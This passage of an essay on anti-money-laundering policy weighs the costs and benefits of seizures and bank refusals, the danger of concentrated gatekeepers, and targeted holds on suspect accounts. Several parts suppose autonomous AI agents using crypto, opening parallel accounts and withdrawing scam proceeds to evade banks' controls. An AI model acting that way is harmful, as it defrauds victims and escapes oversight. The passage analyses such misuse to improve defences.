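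A more basic objection, which J.P. Koning makes in Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), is that seizures are the wrong measure. He draws on records that Dutch police seized from six groups that carried drug money to Colombia as banknotes, typically €300,000 at a time. The service cost 10% to 15% of the money, against perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer. The traffickers paid the difference because they could not easily use a bank, and no count of confiscated cash would include it. The extra cost is like the premium that Russia pays for sanctioned goods. If even a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion cost 10% to move, criminals would be losing $30 billion a year, ten times what the authorities intercept.

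Koning's readers raised good objections in the comments. Six groups caught by the police may not be typical, the fees went to other criminals, and the costs that everybody else pays have to be subtracted, a point Koning accepts. Levi adds that officials often confuse activity, such as filing more reports, with results, such as less crime. He thinks the evidence does not support the conclusion that these controls have substantially reduced any type of crime.

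The June 2026 review *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury), by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, says illicit finance is roughly 2% to 5% of the world economy, as it was decades ago. Judge and Kashyap consider the system an obvious improvement on having no rules but far short of what is possible, which seems the fairest reading. Pol's ratio shows that confiscation cannot justify the spending, and Koning's cases show that the system has other benefits, but nobody has measured the total benefit well enough to compare it with the cost.

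The deterrent may also be weaker against software. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models a criminal's choice between laundering money and using it as it is. The more a criminal can do with dirty money, the less they should need to launder it. A drug trafficker who wants a house needs clean money, but an agent that can pay for servers in cryptocurrency may not.

### Power in a few hands

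Refusal works best at layers with few suppliers, but a mistaken or unfair refusal also does the most harm there. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, without a court order, after it began publishing American diplomatic cables. Donors could still send a cheque or a bank transfer, but a shop that lost both Visa and Mastercard would lose most of its online customers.

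Differences between firms let bad customers in, but they also help honest customers who are wrongly refused. Suppose each bank wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, independently of the others. An honest applicant who tries three banks then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If the three share a blacklist or an identity vendor and always agree, the chance is 1 in 20. Sharing refusals makes it much harder for an agent to profit from applying widely, but it will also leave more honest people without an account.

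Levi describes bankers, and later lawyers and car dealers, as having become "unpaid agents of the state". Judge and Kashyap see a trilemma between effective controls, civil liberties and access to finance. The controls let the government see people's payments in detail, and people who lose an account may never learn why. Private gatekeepers also have their own interests. The large American banks that shut out customers' AI assistants in October 2026 were protecting cheap deposits as well as security. A government that asked them to police agents more widely would give them more grounds to exclude competitors.

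### Refusing an account instead of a group

Much of this harm comes from refusing people for what they have in common with criminals, such as their country or line of business. Gatekeepers can instead act on the conduct of particular accounts, as the blacklist that the spam researchers proposed for issuing banks would have done.

One version is a temporary hold. The law firm Davis+Gilbert (2026) suggests that US regulators could authorise banks to pause suspicious wires linked to scams, and protect banks that do so in good faith from liability. Many states already allow holds of some kind. A hold delays an honest customer by a few days but doesn't close their account.

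Holding payments works well when the bank also closes accounts quickly. In the invented example, suppose the bank holds each payment into a new account for two days. If it closes the account after ten days, the agent can still withdraw eight days of payments, and the yearly flow falls only from $608,000 to about $487,000. If it closes the account after two days, the agent can withdraw nothing, however many parallel accounts it opens. The Middlesex case was somewhat similar. Chase froze the account with about $134,000 from one victim and almost $100,000 from others still in it, although the first victim got his money back only after a lawsuit and a reporter's questions.

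Receiving banks are well placed to do this because they can see the pattern of payments and ought to know who controls the account, as the Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026) argues. A retired FBI agent told ProPublica that an account used only for wires is a big red flag. Ahmad and Deodhar's method, which scores each account by its connections, would run on a bank's existing database. Judge and Kashyap think there is a lot of room for such improvements before greater effectiveness has to reduce liberty or access.

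Targeting works only when there is conduct to act on, so it would miss the translating agent, as the brand owners' complaints would. It would also miss harms that are cheap to carry out, because they leave too little trace in an account. To exclude every unowned agent, a government would have to check everyone else's identity as well and accept the burdens that brings.

Sharing warnings about suspect accounts can also harm innocent businesses. In 2023, one such account at Chase was in the name of Middlesex Truck and Coach, a family garage that had never banked there. If American banks had exchanged the names on suspect accounts, other banks might have refused to serve the garage.
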